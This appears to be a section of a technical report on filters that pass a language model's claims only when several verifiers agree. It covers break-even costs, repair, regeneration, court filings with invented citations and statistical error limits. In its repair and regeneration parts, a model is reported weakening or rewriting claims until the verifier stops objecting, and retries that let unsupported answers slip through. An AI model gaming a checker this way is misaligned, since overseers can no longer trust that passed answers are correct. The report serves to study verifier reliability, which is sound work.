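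None of these studies compares escalation with unanimity at equal precision. They report accuracy or balanced accuracy, so they support using escalation to keep a strong model's accuracy at a lower price, but they don't show that it is better than unanimity for reaching very high precision. An operator who needs very high precision could accept only confident passes and escalate everything else, which is close to what GauntletScore does.

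### What unanimity has in its favour

All of these alternatives need information that an operator may not have. An operator needs labelled claims to choose a threshold, a number of vetoes or a set of weights, and to use methods that guarantee a limit on the error rate. Thresholds and escalation also require probabilities that reflect how likely a verdict is to be correct. The unanimity rule needs only a verdict from each verifier, so an operator can use it before any claims have been labelled.

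A threshold chosen on a small labelled sample can easily miss its accuracy target on new items. Li and colleagues simulated choosing an escalation threshold with about 100 labels, aiming to lose no more than two points of accuracy. The cheapest threshold that met this target in the sample had about a 45% chance of missing it on new items. A more cautious rule, which allowed for sampling error, reduced the risk to about 5% but sent more items to the expensive model. In a live test on two new sets of questions, the cautious rule matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of the items and saved only a quarter of the cost.

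Settings also transfer badly from one kind of text to another. To stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy, Li and colleagues needed no escalation on one benchmark, a threshold of 0.8 on the second and 0.99 on the third. Liu and colleagues found that a decision model's overconfidence depended much more on the dataset than on the model. Unlike learned weights, the unanimity rule guarantees a false-accept rate no higher than its strictest member's on any text, because it accepts only claims that every member accepts.

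The rule is also easy to explain. An auditor who asks why a filter rejected a claim can see which verifier rejected it and, if that verifier is a chain-of-thought judge, read its stated reasons. A score of 0.47 from a trained combination of 12 signals is harder to explain to a doctor or a regulator. But other rules can be just as transparent. A policy of "pass if the strong verifier approves" is simpler, and Hobbs and Hinson made their more complex system easier to audit by fixing the weights in advance instead of learning them.

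"No tuning" is also only partly true, because someone has to choose the verifiers, write the judge's prompt and set the classifier's threshold, as the trouble with neutral probabilities in the test by Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues showed. Without labels, an operator also cannot tell whether a second verifier is nearly as good as the first or more like the weak one in the example, whose veto blocks 21 supported claims for each error it stops.

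This last problem takes little labeling to solve, because the operator only needs to label a sample of the claims that the main verifier passed and the other rejected. In the example, about 48 of 50 such claims would be supported. The true ratio could then be anywhere from about 6 to 90 supported claims per unsupported one. That range is wide, but even its low end shows that the veto discards several supported claims for each unsupported one it catches. If the sample instead contained 25 supported claims and 25 unsupported ones, the veto would be worth keeping in almost any filter that needs high precision.

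Unanimity is most defensible when the verifiers are about equally good and make different mistakes, when the kind of text changes too often for labels to stay useful, and when rejecting a claim does little harm because a person reviews it or the text reads well without it. It also suits verifiers that return no usable probability. When one verifier is clearly stronger than the others, the operator should normally use that one alone and raise its threshold if it has one. When a few hundred labelled claims are available, the operator should at least compare unanimity with a higher threshold at equal recall before accepting the loss of recall.

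## When unsupported claims are costly

Requiring a second verifier to agree is worthwhile only if passing an unsupported claim is sufficiently more harmful than losing a supported one. The required difference in harm depends on the verifiers and on how the filter handles rejected claims.

### The break-even rule

Let H be the harm of passing an unsupported claim and L the harm of losing a supported one, both in the same unit, such as dollars. If a second verifier newly stops u unsupported claims and newly rejects s supported ones, it saves u × H and costs s × L. It is therefore worth adding if

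H ÷ L > s ÷ u.

The right-hand side is the loss per error stopped, meaning the number of supported claims rejected for each unsupported claim stopped. In the example of 1,000 claims, a second independent verifier rejects another 72 supported claims and stops another 42 unsupported ones, so the break-even ratio is about 1.7. The second verifier is worth adding if the operator thinks a wrong pass is twice as bad as a wrong rejection, but not if they think the two are equally bad. The third verifier rejects 5.1 supported claims for each unsupported one it stops, so it isn't worth adding even for an operator who thinks a wrong pass is four times as bad. The break-even ratio can be higher with real verifiers. When Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues paired a classifier with language models, the loss per error stopped ranged from 1.4 to 12.

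The second verifier also costs money to run. It only has to read the 780 claims that the first one passed. If each check costs c, the verifier is worth adding if 42H is greater than 72L + 780c, or

H ÷ L > 1.7 + 18.6 × (c ÷ L).

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) paid $6.34 for 906 checks by GPT-5.4, or about 0.7 cents each. At that price, computing costs 13 cents per unsupported claim stopped. This raises the break-even ratio from 1.7 to only 1.8 if losing a supported claim costs a dollar, but to 3.0 if it costs ten cents. Computing costs therefore matter mainly for text in which each claim is worth little.

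H and L are averages, and real claims vary a lot. A wrong dose usually does more harm than a wrong admission date. An operator can therefore require agreement only for the kinds of claim where a wrong pass is especially harmful, and use one verifier for the rest.

### What happens to a rejected claim

The ratio of 1.7 applies only if the filter deletes every claim it rejects. Other ways of handling rejected claims change both the harm avoided and the value lost. The table below applies three of them to the 114 claims that the second verifier newly rejects. It assumes that a visible warning halves the harm of an unsupported claim and removes a tenth of the value of a supported one, though both figures are invented. It also assumes that human reviewers make no mistakes and that each review costs R.

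| Treatment | Cost | Saving | Second verifier is worth adding if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 72L | 42H | H > 1.7L |
| Visible warning | 7.2L | 21H | H > 0.34L |
| Human review | 114R | 42H | H > 2.7R |

If rejected claims carry a warning, the second verifier is worth adding even if passing an unsupported claim does only half as much harm as losing a supported one. But that depends on readers taking the warnings seriously, and the second verifier makes the warnings less reliable. It lowers the share of warnings that are on unsupported claims from 64% to 54%.

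General caution may not be enough to protect readers either. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points. The doctors had training in using AI and could choose whether to consult the model. The trial didn't test warnings on individual claims, which may work better.

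Human review avoids losing supported claims but adds the cost of reviewers' time. At $2 per review, the second verifier is worth adding if passing an unsupported claim does more than about $5.40 of harm.

Some operators have people review the claims that pass instead of the ones that fail. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, study this arrangement for mathematical proofs written by AI, where valid proofs can be rare and experts have little time. If b is the share of proofs that are valid, r the filter's recall and f its false-accept rate, the number of reviews per valid proof kept is

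1 + f(1 − b) ÷ (rb),

which is 1 divided by the filter's precision. If 5% of the proofs are valid, a single verifier with the usual rates of 90% and 30% leaves experts with 7.3 reviews per valid proof. Two independent verifiers reduce this to 3.1, but they lose 19% of the valid proofs instead of 10%. When a valid proof is a rare discovery, saving the experts' time may not justify that loss.

### How deletion can do harm

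Deleting a supported claim can make the rest of the text dangerous. Suppose a patient takes simvastatin, and a language model writes an answer about treating her infection. The answer recommends the antibiotic clarithromycin, then tells her to stop taking simvastatin during the treatment because the two drugs interact. This warning depends on both the patient's record, which lists simvastatin, and the drug leaflet, which describes the interaction. An NLI classifier that compares the warning with one sentence at a time may well reject it. The filter then deletes the warning and leaves the recommendation, which is supported but dangerous to the patient without the warning.

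In *Debating the Unspoken*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe half-truths, which are factually correct but mislead by omitting context, as a blind spot for fact-checking systems that look for explicit falsehoods. A filter that deletes claims can create half-truths, and running more verifiers on the surviving claims won't reveal them, because each one is correct on its own.

For a safety warning, L may be as large as H. The ratio is then about 1, below the break-even point of 1.7, so the operator shouldn't let a second verifier delete such claims. It would be safer to display them with a note that the filter could not confirm them, or to withhold the recommendation along with the warning.

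Deletion is also risky when the evidence is incomplete. A filter would have deleted the sound clinical advice that GPT-5 marked as unsupported in Ren's evaluation of MAM-AI.

The classifiers' low recall on some of the INTEGROUND datasets suggests that a filter rejects supported claims most often when they combine several sentences. According to a summary on the claim-checking site Lenz, Seo and colleagues also found that verifiers disagree more on claims that take several steps of reasoning, and the unanimity rule rejects any claim on which they disagree.

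Average recall can hide heavy losses among claims that combine several sentences. Suppose that 600 of the 800 supported claims each rest on a single sentence and 200 combine several. Each verifier passes 95% of the first kind and 75% of the second, so it still passes 90% overall. If their errors are independent within each kind, two verifiers that must agree pass 90% of the single-sentence claims but only 56% of the combined ones. Overall recall is about 82%, close to the 81% in the original example. But readers often need the combined claims most, because noticing an interaction between two documents takes more work than finding a single sentence in the source.

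### Repair, and the cardiology study

A filter can also try to correct the claims it rejects. *Beyond Static Summarization* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes ProMem, a system that stores facts from conversations for later use. If an entry fails an entailment check, ProMem splits it into atomic facts and keeps those that pass. A language model revises or discards the others. The researchers did this because discarding the whole entry could remove valid information.

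Masimov and colleagues tested repair on medical answers. They wrote 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines, and GPT-5.4 answered them from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, split each answer into atomic claims, compared every claim about the guidelines with five retrieved passages, and labelled it supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, up to three times. The team tried four ways of dividing and searching the guidelines and ran each three times. They checked all 606 refuted claims by hand, and a practising internist confirmed the apparent hallucinations.

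With the best search method, 78 of the 154 flags (50.6%) were on true hallucinations. This figure understates the verifier's precision under the definition of "unsupported" that a filter uses. Across all four search methods, 284 of the 606 flags (47%) were on true hallucinations. Another 50 were on claims that were correct according to some other source but not covered by the guidelines, and 37 were on claims that followed a different version of a guideline. Counting these as unsupported raises the share of justified flags to 61%.

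The best search method caught 47 of the 59 distinct hallucinations that the internist confirmed, counting a hallucination as caught if any of three runs flagged it. An average run caught 24, or 41%. Counting this way applies the unanimity rule to repeated checks, since a claim passes only if all three runs accept it, and the repetition helped a lot here. Some of the gain may not be real, though, because each run seems to have started from a newly written answer, and a run cannot catch an error that its answer doesn't contain. The 59 also exclude any hallucinations that every search method missed in every run, so the true recall is probably lower.

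To estimate how many errors the verifier had missed, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts. Five were wrong. Because the sample included every claim a second model had disputed, the estimated error rate among all accepted claims is 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. All five errors were near misses, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170.

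The second model, GPT-5.4, rechecked 300 claims that the first verifier had labelled as supported, and it refuted 11 of them. The internist found that 3 of those 11 claims were wrong and 8 were correct. Giving GPT-5.4 a veto would reject about 2.7 correct claims for each wrong one and lower the estimated error rate from 3.2% to 2.2%. Because only 11 claims were disputed, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 9 correct claims rejected for each wrong one.

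This veto is also more lenient than the unanimity rule, because it applies only when GPT-5.4 refutes a claim. GPT-5.4 labelled one of the other wrong claims "unverifiable", which the unanimity rule would count as a rejection. Masimov and colleagues don't report how many correct claims received that label, so it's unclear how many the unanimity rule would reject. They propose testing that rule next. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4 wrote the answers, so it may miss its own errors when judging them.

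Repair often worked, but it also created errors. Of the 59 confirmed hallucinations, 38 were fully corrected and 8 were weakened into more defensible claims. Of the 75 distinct claims that the verifier had refuted by mistake, 15 ended up wrong because GPT-5.4 rewrote a correct statement to satisfy the objection.

Suppose the filter in the example of 1,000 claims sends the 42 unsupported and 72 supported claims to be rewritten. At these rates, rewriting fixes about 27 of the unsupported claims (38 in 59) and turns about 14 of the supported ones into errors (15 in 75). The second verifier then removes a net 13 errors, compared with 42 under deletion. This estimate is rough because the rates come from a different verifier, but it shows that a wrong rejection can do more harm under repair than under deletion.

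Masimov and colleagues conclude that only 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error. This figure covers only the 49 genuine errors among claims the verifier was still refuting when the rewriting stopped, and leaves out errors the verifier had accepted. They estimate that 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims were errors, or about one for every four answers, though the number could be as low as 95 or as high as 963.

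### The regeneration trap

A system can discard a rejected answer rather than repair it, and ask the model for new ones until one passes. This works if the model can produce a supported answer. If the documents don't contain the answer, every attempt is unsupported, and each retry adds another chance that the verifiers will accept one by mistake.

The two independent verifiers in the example together pass 9% of unsupported claims. The chance that the pair rejects ten independent attempts in a row is 0.91¹⁰, or 39%, so at least one gets through 61% of the time. With a single verifier that passes 30%, that figure would be 97%. If the system retries without limit, an unsupported answer is certain to get through eventually.

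Suppose that users ask 1,000 questions. For 800 of them every attempt is supported, and for the other 200 no supported answer exists. Each answer consists of one claim, and the system stops at the first answer that both verifiers pass:

| Attempts allowed | Supported answers passed | Unsupported answers passed | Precision, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 648 | 18 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 771 | 34 | 95.7 |
| 3 | 795 | 49 | 94.2 |
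| 4 | 799 | 63 | 92.7 |
| 10 | 800 | 122 | 86.8 |

With ten attempts, the two verifiers together have lower precision than one verifier has with a single attempt (92.3%).

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. The risk is smaller if the model repeats the same wrong answer, because the verifiers will probably keep rejecting it. It is also smaller if errors are much more convincing on some questions than on others. If unsupported answers pass 17% of the time on half of the unanswerable questions and 1% of the time on the rest, the average is still 9%, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes falls from 61% to 47%.

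However, a model given the verifier's objections can write its next attempt to avoid them. In the cardiology study, rewriting stopped once the verifier no longer refuted anything, which happened in 85% to 95% of cases. Masimov and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the answer was correct, because the model may have weakened a claim until the verifier accepted it.

Limiting the number of attempts helps. In the example, 85% of the questions still open after two rejections have no supported answer, so a system that stops there and replies that the documents don't answer the question will usually be right. The second attempt adds 123 supported answers and 16 unsupported ones, which may well be worth it, but the fourth adds about three unsupported answers for each supported one.

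### Court filings

Unsupported claims do clear harm in court, where lawyers and people representing themselves have filed documents citing cases that a language model invented. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, tracks court decisions that deal with such filings. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 17 May 2026 it listed 1,455. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology vendor. These numbers count court decisions, so they don't measure how many filings contain invented material or how much of the growth comes from courts looking harder.

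In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one of the best-known cases, the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. For this case, Charlotin's database lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. In an Arizona case, a judge found that 12 of the 19 cases cited in a brief were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported" (Cronkite News, 2025). Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford notes that the database also includes citations of overturned cases.

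A support check catches some of these failures but not others:

| Failure | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Looking it up in a case-law database |
| The quotation is false | Searching the text of the decision |
| The case exists but doesn't say what the filing claims | Verifiers that compare the claim with the decision |
| A later court has overturned the case | A service that tracks how later courts treated it |
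| The filing invents testimony | Verifiers that compare the claim with the trial record |

Requiring two verifiers to agree is most useful for misrepresented cases, where the verifiers have to interpret a long text. Detecting an invented case takes only a reliable lookup, but a search program may find a real case with a similar name and pass it to both verifiers. Adding verifiers doesn't help with an overturned case, because the old decision does support the claim, so every verifier that reads it should mark the claim as supported.

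A filter can check for invented testimony more easily if it has the trial record. A lawyer in a New Mexico murder appeal submitted police testimony that ChatGPT had made up, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A filter that checked the brief only against case law would have had no evidence of what the police said.

The writing model's claims still need checking even when it has access to real cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

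Some courts now explicitly make filers responsible for the accuracy of their citations. The Supreme Court of Florida's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) requires anyone who signs a filing to represent that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", and authorises sanctions for violations. It took effect on 15 June 2026 and also applies to people who file without a lawyer, according to the National Law Review.

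A strict filter suits this work because a lawyer can read a rejected case and restore the citation if it was correct. If each review takes 15 minutes and costs $75, the example's 2.7 reviews per error stopped cost about $200. An error that gets through could lead to a fine of thousands of dollars and damage the client's case. The lawyer who signs the filing is still responsible for the citations that passed, so the filter can help a lawyer decide which citations to read first but cannot replace reading them.

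### Error limits set from labelled data

An operator may need to promise that no more than, for example, 2% of the claims that pass are wrong. A statistical procedure called Learn-then-Test can provide such a limit for any verifier or panel that returns a score. *ThinkJev* (2026) applies it to a model that decides when its own confidence is high enough. The operator labels a sample of claims and starts with the strictest threshold. The operator then counts the errors among the claims that pass and calculates the highest error rate plausible at 95% confidence. If that rate is below 2%, the operator repeats the test with the next, looser threshold. When a threshold fails, the operator stops and uses the last one that succeeded.

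The resulting promise has two parts. With 95% probability over the choice of the labelled sample, at most 2% of the claims that pass will be wrong, provided that new claims come from the same distribution as the sample. Even if the sample contains no errors, it needs at least

n = ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α)

passed claims, where α is the error limit and δ is the permitted chance that the promise fails. For a limit of 2% and a δ of 5%, that is 149 claims. A limit of 1% takes 299.

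When verifiers return only labels, the unanimity rule has a single setting, so an operator can test whether the rule meets an error limit but cannot adjust the rule. The two independent verifiers in the example have an error rate of 2.7% among passed claims. A sample of 300 passed claims would typically contain eight errors, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4.8% and would just justify a promise of at most 5%. Labelling more claims would not justify a promise of at most 2%, except by luck, because the true rate is higher than that.

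*Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) combines the scores of several agents and lowers the result when they disagree about the facts. Disagreement therefore counts against a claim but doesn't automatically block it, as it would under unanimous voting. The method uses Learn-then-Test to set a threshold that limits the expected share of wrong acceptances. At a 2% limit, it recalled 71.7% of supported claims, compared with 47.4% for simpler baselines. Because the limit applies to an expected share, an individual batch of claims can still exceed it.

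Unanimous answers can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues had a language model answer each medical question eight times, and on the MedQA benchmark 100 of the 746 unanimous first votes (13.4%) were wrong. Because a vote count cannot distinguish these from the correct ones, they measured whether the eight written explanations supported one another, then searched for evidence against the answer and asked the model again. Wrong answers then changed 14% to 26.5% of the time, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% for correct ones.

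With a limit of 15%, the system answered a little over half of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. Since 13.4% is already below the limit, many of the refusals were probably due more to the small labelled sample than to the quality of the votes. With more labelled data from the same field, the system answered about nine in ten.

A limit can also apply to the supported claims that a filter loses. Nie and colleagues allowed their filters to reject at most 5% of valid mathematical proofs, then measured how many invalid ones each filter caught. They had one model judge every proof 16 times and tried both extreme rules. "Pessimistic" voting rejects a proof if any of the 16 votes is a rejection, which is the unanimity rule, and "optimistic" voting is the unanimous-flag rule. They also tried an adjustable number of rejecting votes. Their own method, OSVerify, has a model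 look for specific errors, and it rejects a proof only if repeated checks confirm that one of those errors is serious. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the results on three sets of proofs were:

| Invalid proofs rejected, % | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity rule | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Unanimous-flag rule | 19.7 | 33.3 | 29.8 |
| Adjustable number of votes | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
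| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |

The zeros appear where the unanimity rule rejected more than 5% of the valid proofs and Nie and colleagues replaced it with a filter that passes everything, so they don't show that the rule itself failed to catch invalid proofs. With GPT-5 mini as the judge on Hard2Verify, the unanimity rule stayed within the 5% limit and caught 82.9% of the invalid proofs, the same share as the adjustable vote. The test favours filters that keep valid proofs, so it provides little evidence about which rule is best when the main concern is accepting invalid ones.

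Nie and colleagues chose the adjustable thresholds on the same proofs they used for the test, which makes those methods look better than they are. In a smaller test, they set the thresholds using 100 other valid proofs. To be 90% confident of losing at most 5% of valid proofs, they had to set the threshold at the second-highest rejection score among the 100. For ordinary voting, that score was 16 rejections out of 16, so the filter could never reject anything. It met the limit but caught none of the 58 invalid proofs. OSVerify caught 45 of them and rejected 2 of the 50 valid ones. An operator therefore needs to know how many invalid proofs a filter catches, as well as whether it meets the error limit.

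Some calibration methods do not guarantee an error rate. *JuryProbe* (2026) measures how often all the judges on a panel accept the same false claim, and compares this with the rate expected if their errors were independent. An operator can use the comparison to decide when a panel that works without sources needs to hand over to a verifier that consults evidence, but *JuryProbe* acknowledges that this rule cannot be set to achieve a specified error rate.

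All these guarantees assume that the labels are right and that new claims resemble the labelled ones. *GridAnchor* (2026), which checks the claims of AI agents that run energy systems, notes that the second assumption can fail when the seasons change or an operator replaces an agent. In a hallucination filter, it could fail with a new kind of document, or after an update to the model that writes the text or to one of the verifiers. Whoever runs the filter then needs a new labelled sample.

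Particular kinds of claim can also have a much higher error rate than the average. If drug doses make up a twentieth of the claims that pass, 10% of the doses could be wrong even with an overall error rate of 2%. Wang and colleagues partly address this by setting separate thresholds for unanimous and disputed answers. An operator could do the same for doses, but would have to label enough of them to set the threshold.

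Regeneration also violates the assumption, because answers that reach the verifiers on later attempts are more likely to come from questions with no supported answer. In the example of 1,000 questions, 2.7% of the answers that pass are wrong if the system allows one attempt, and 13% are wrong if it allows ten. An operator who measured the error rate on first attempts and then turned on regeneration could exceed a promised limit of 5% without changing either verifier.
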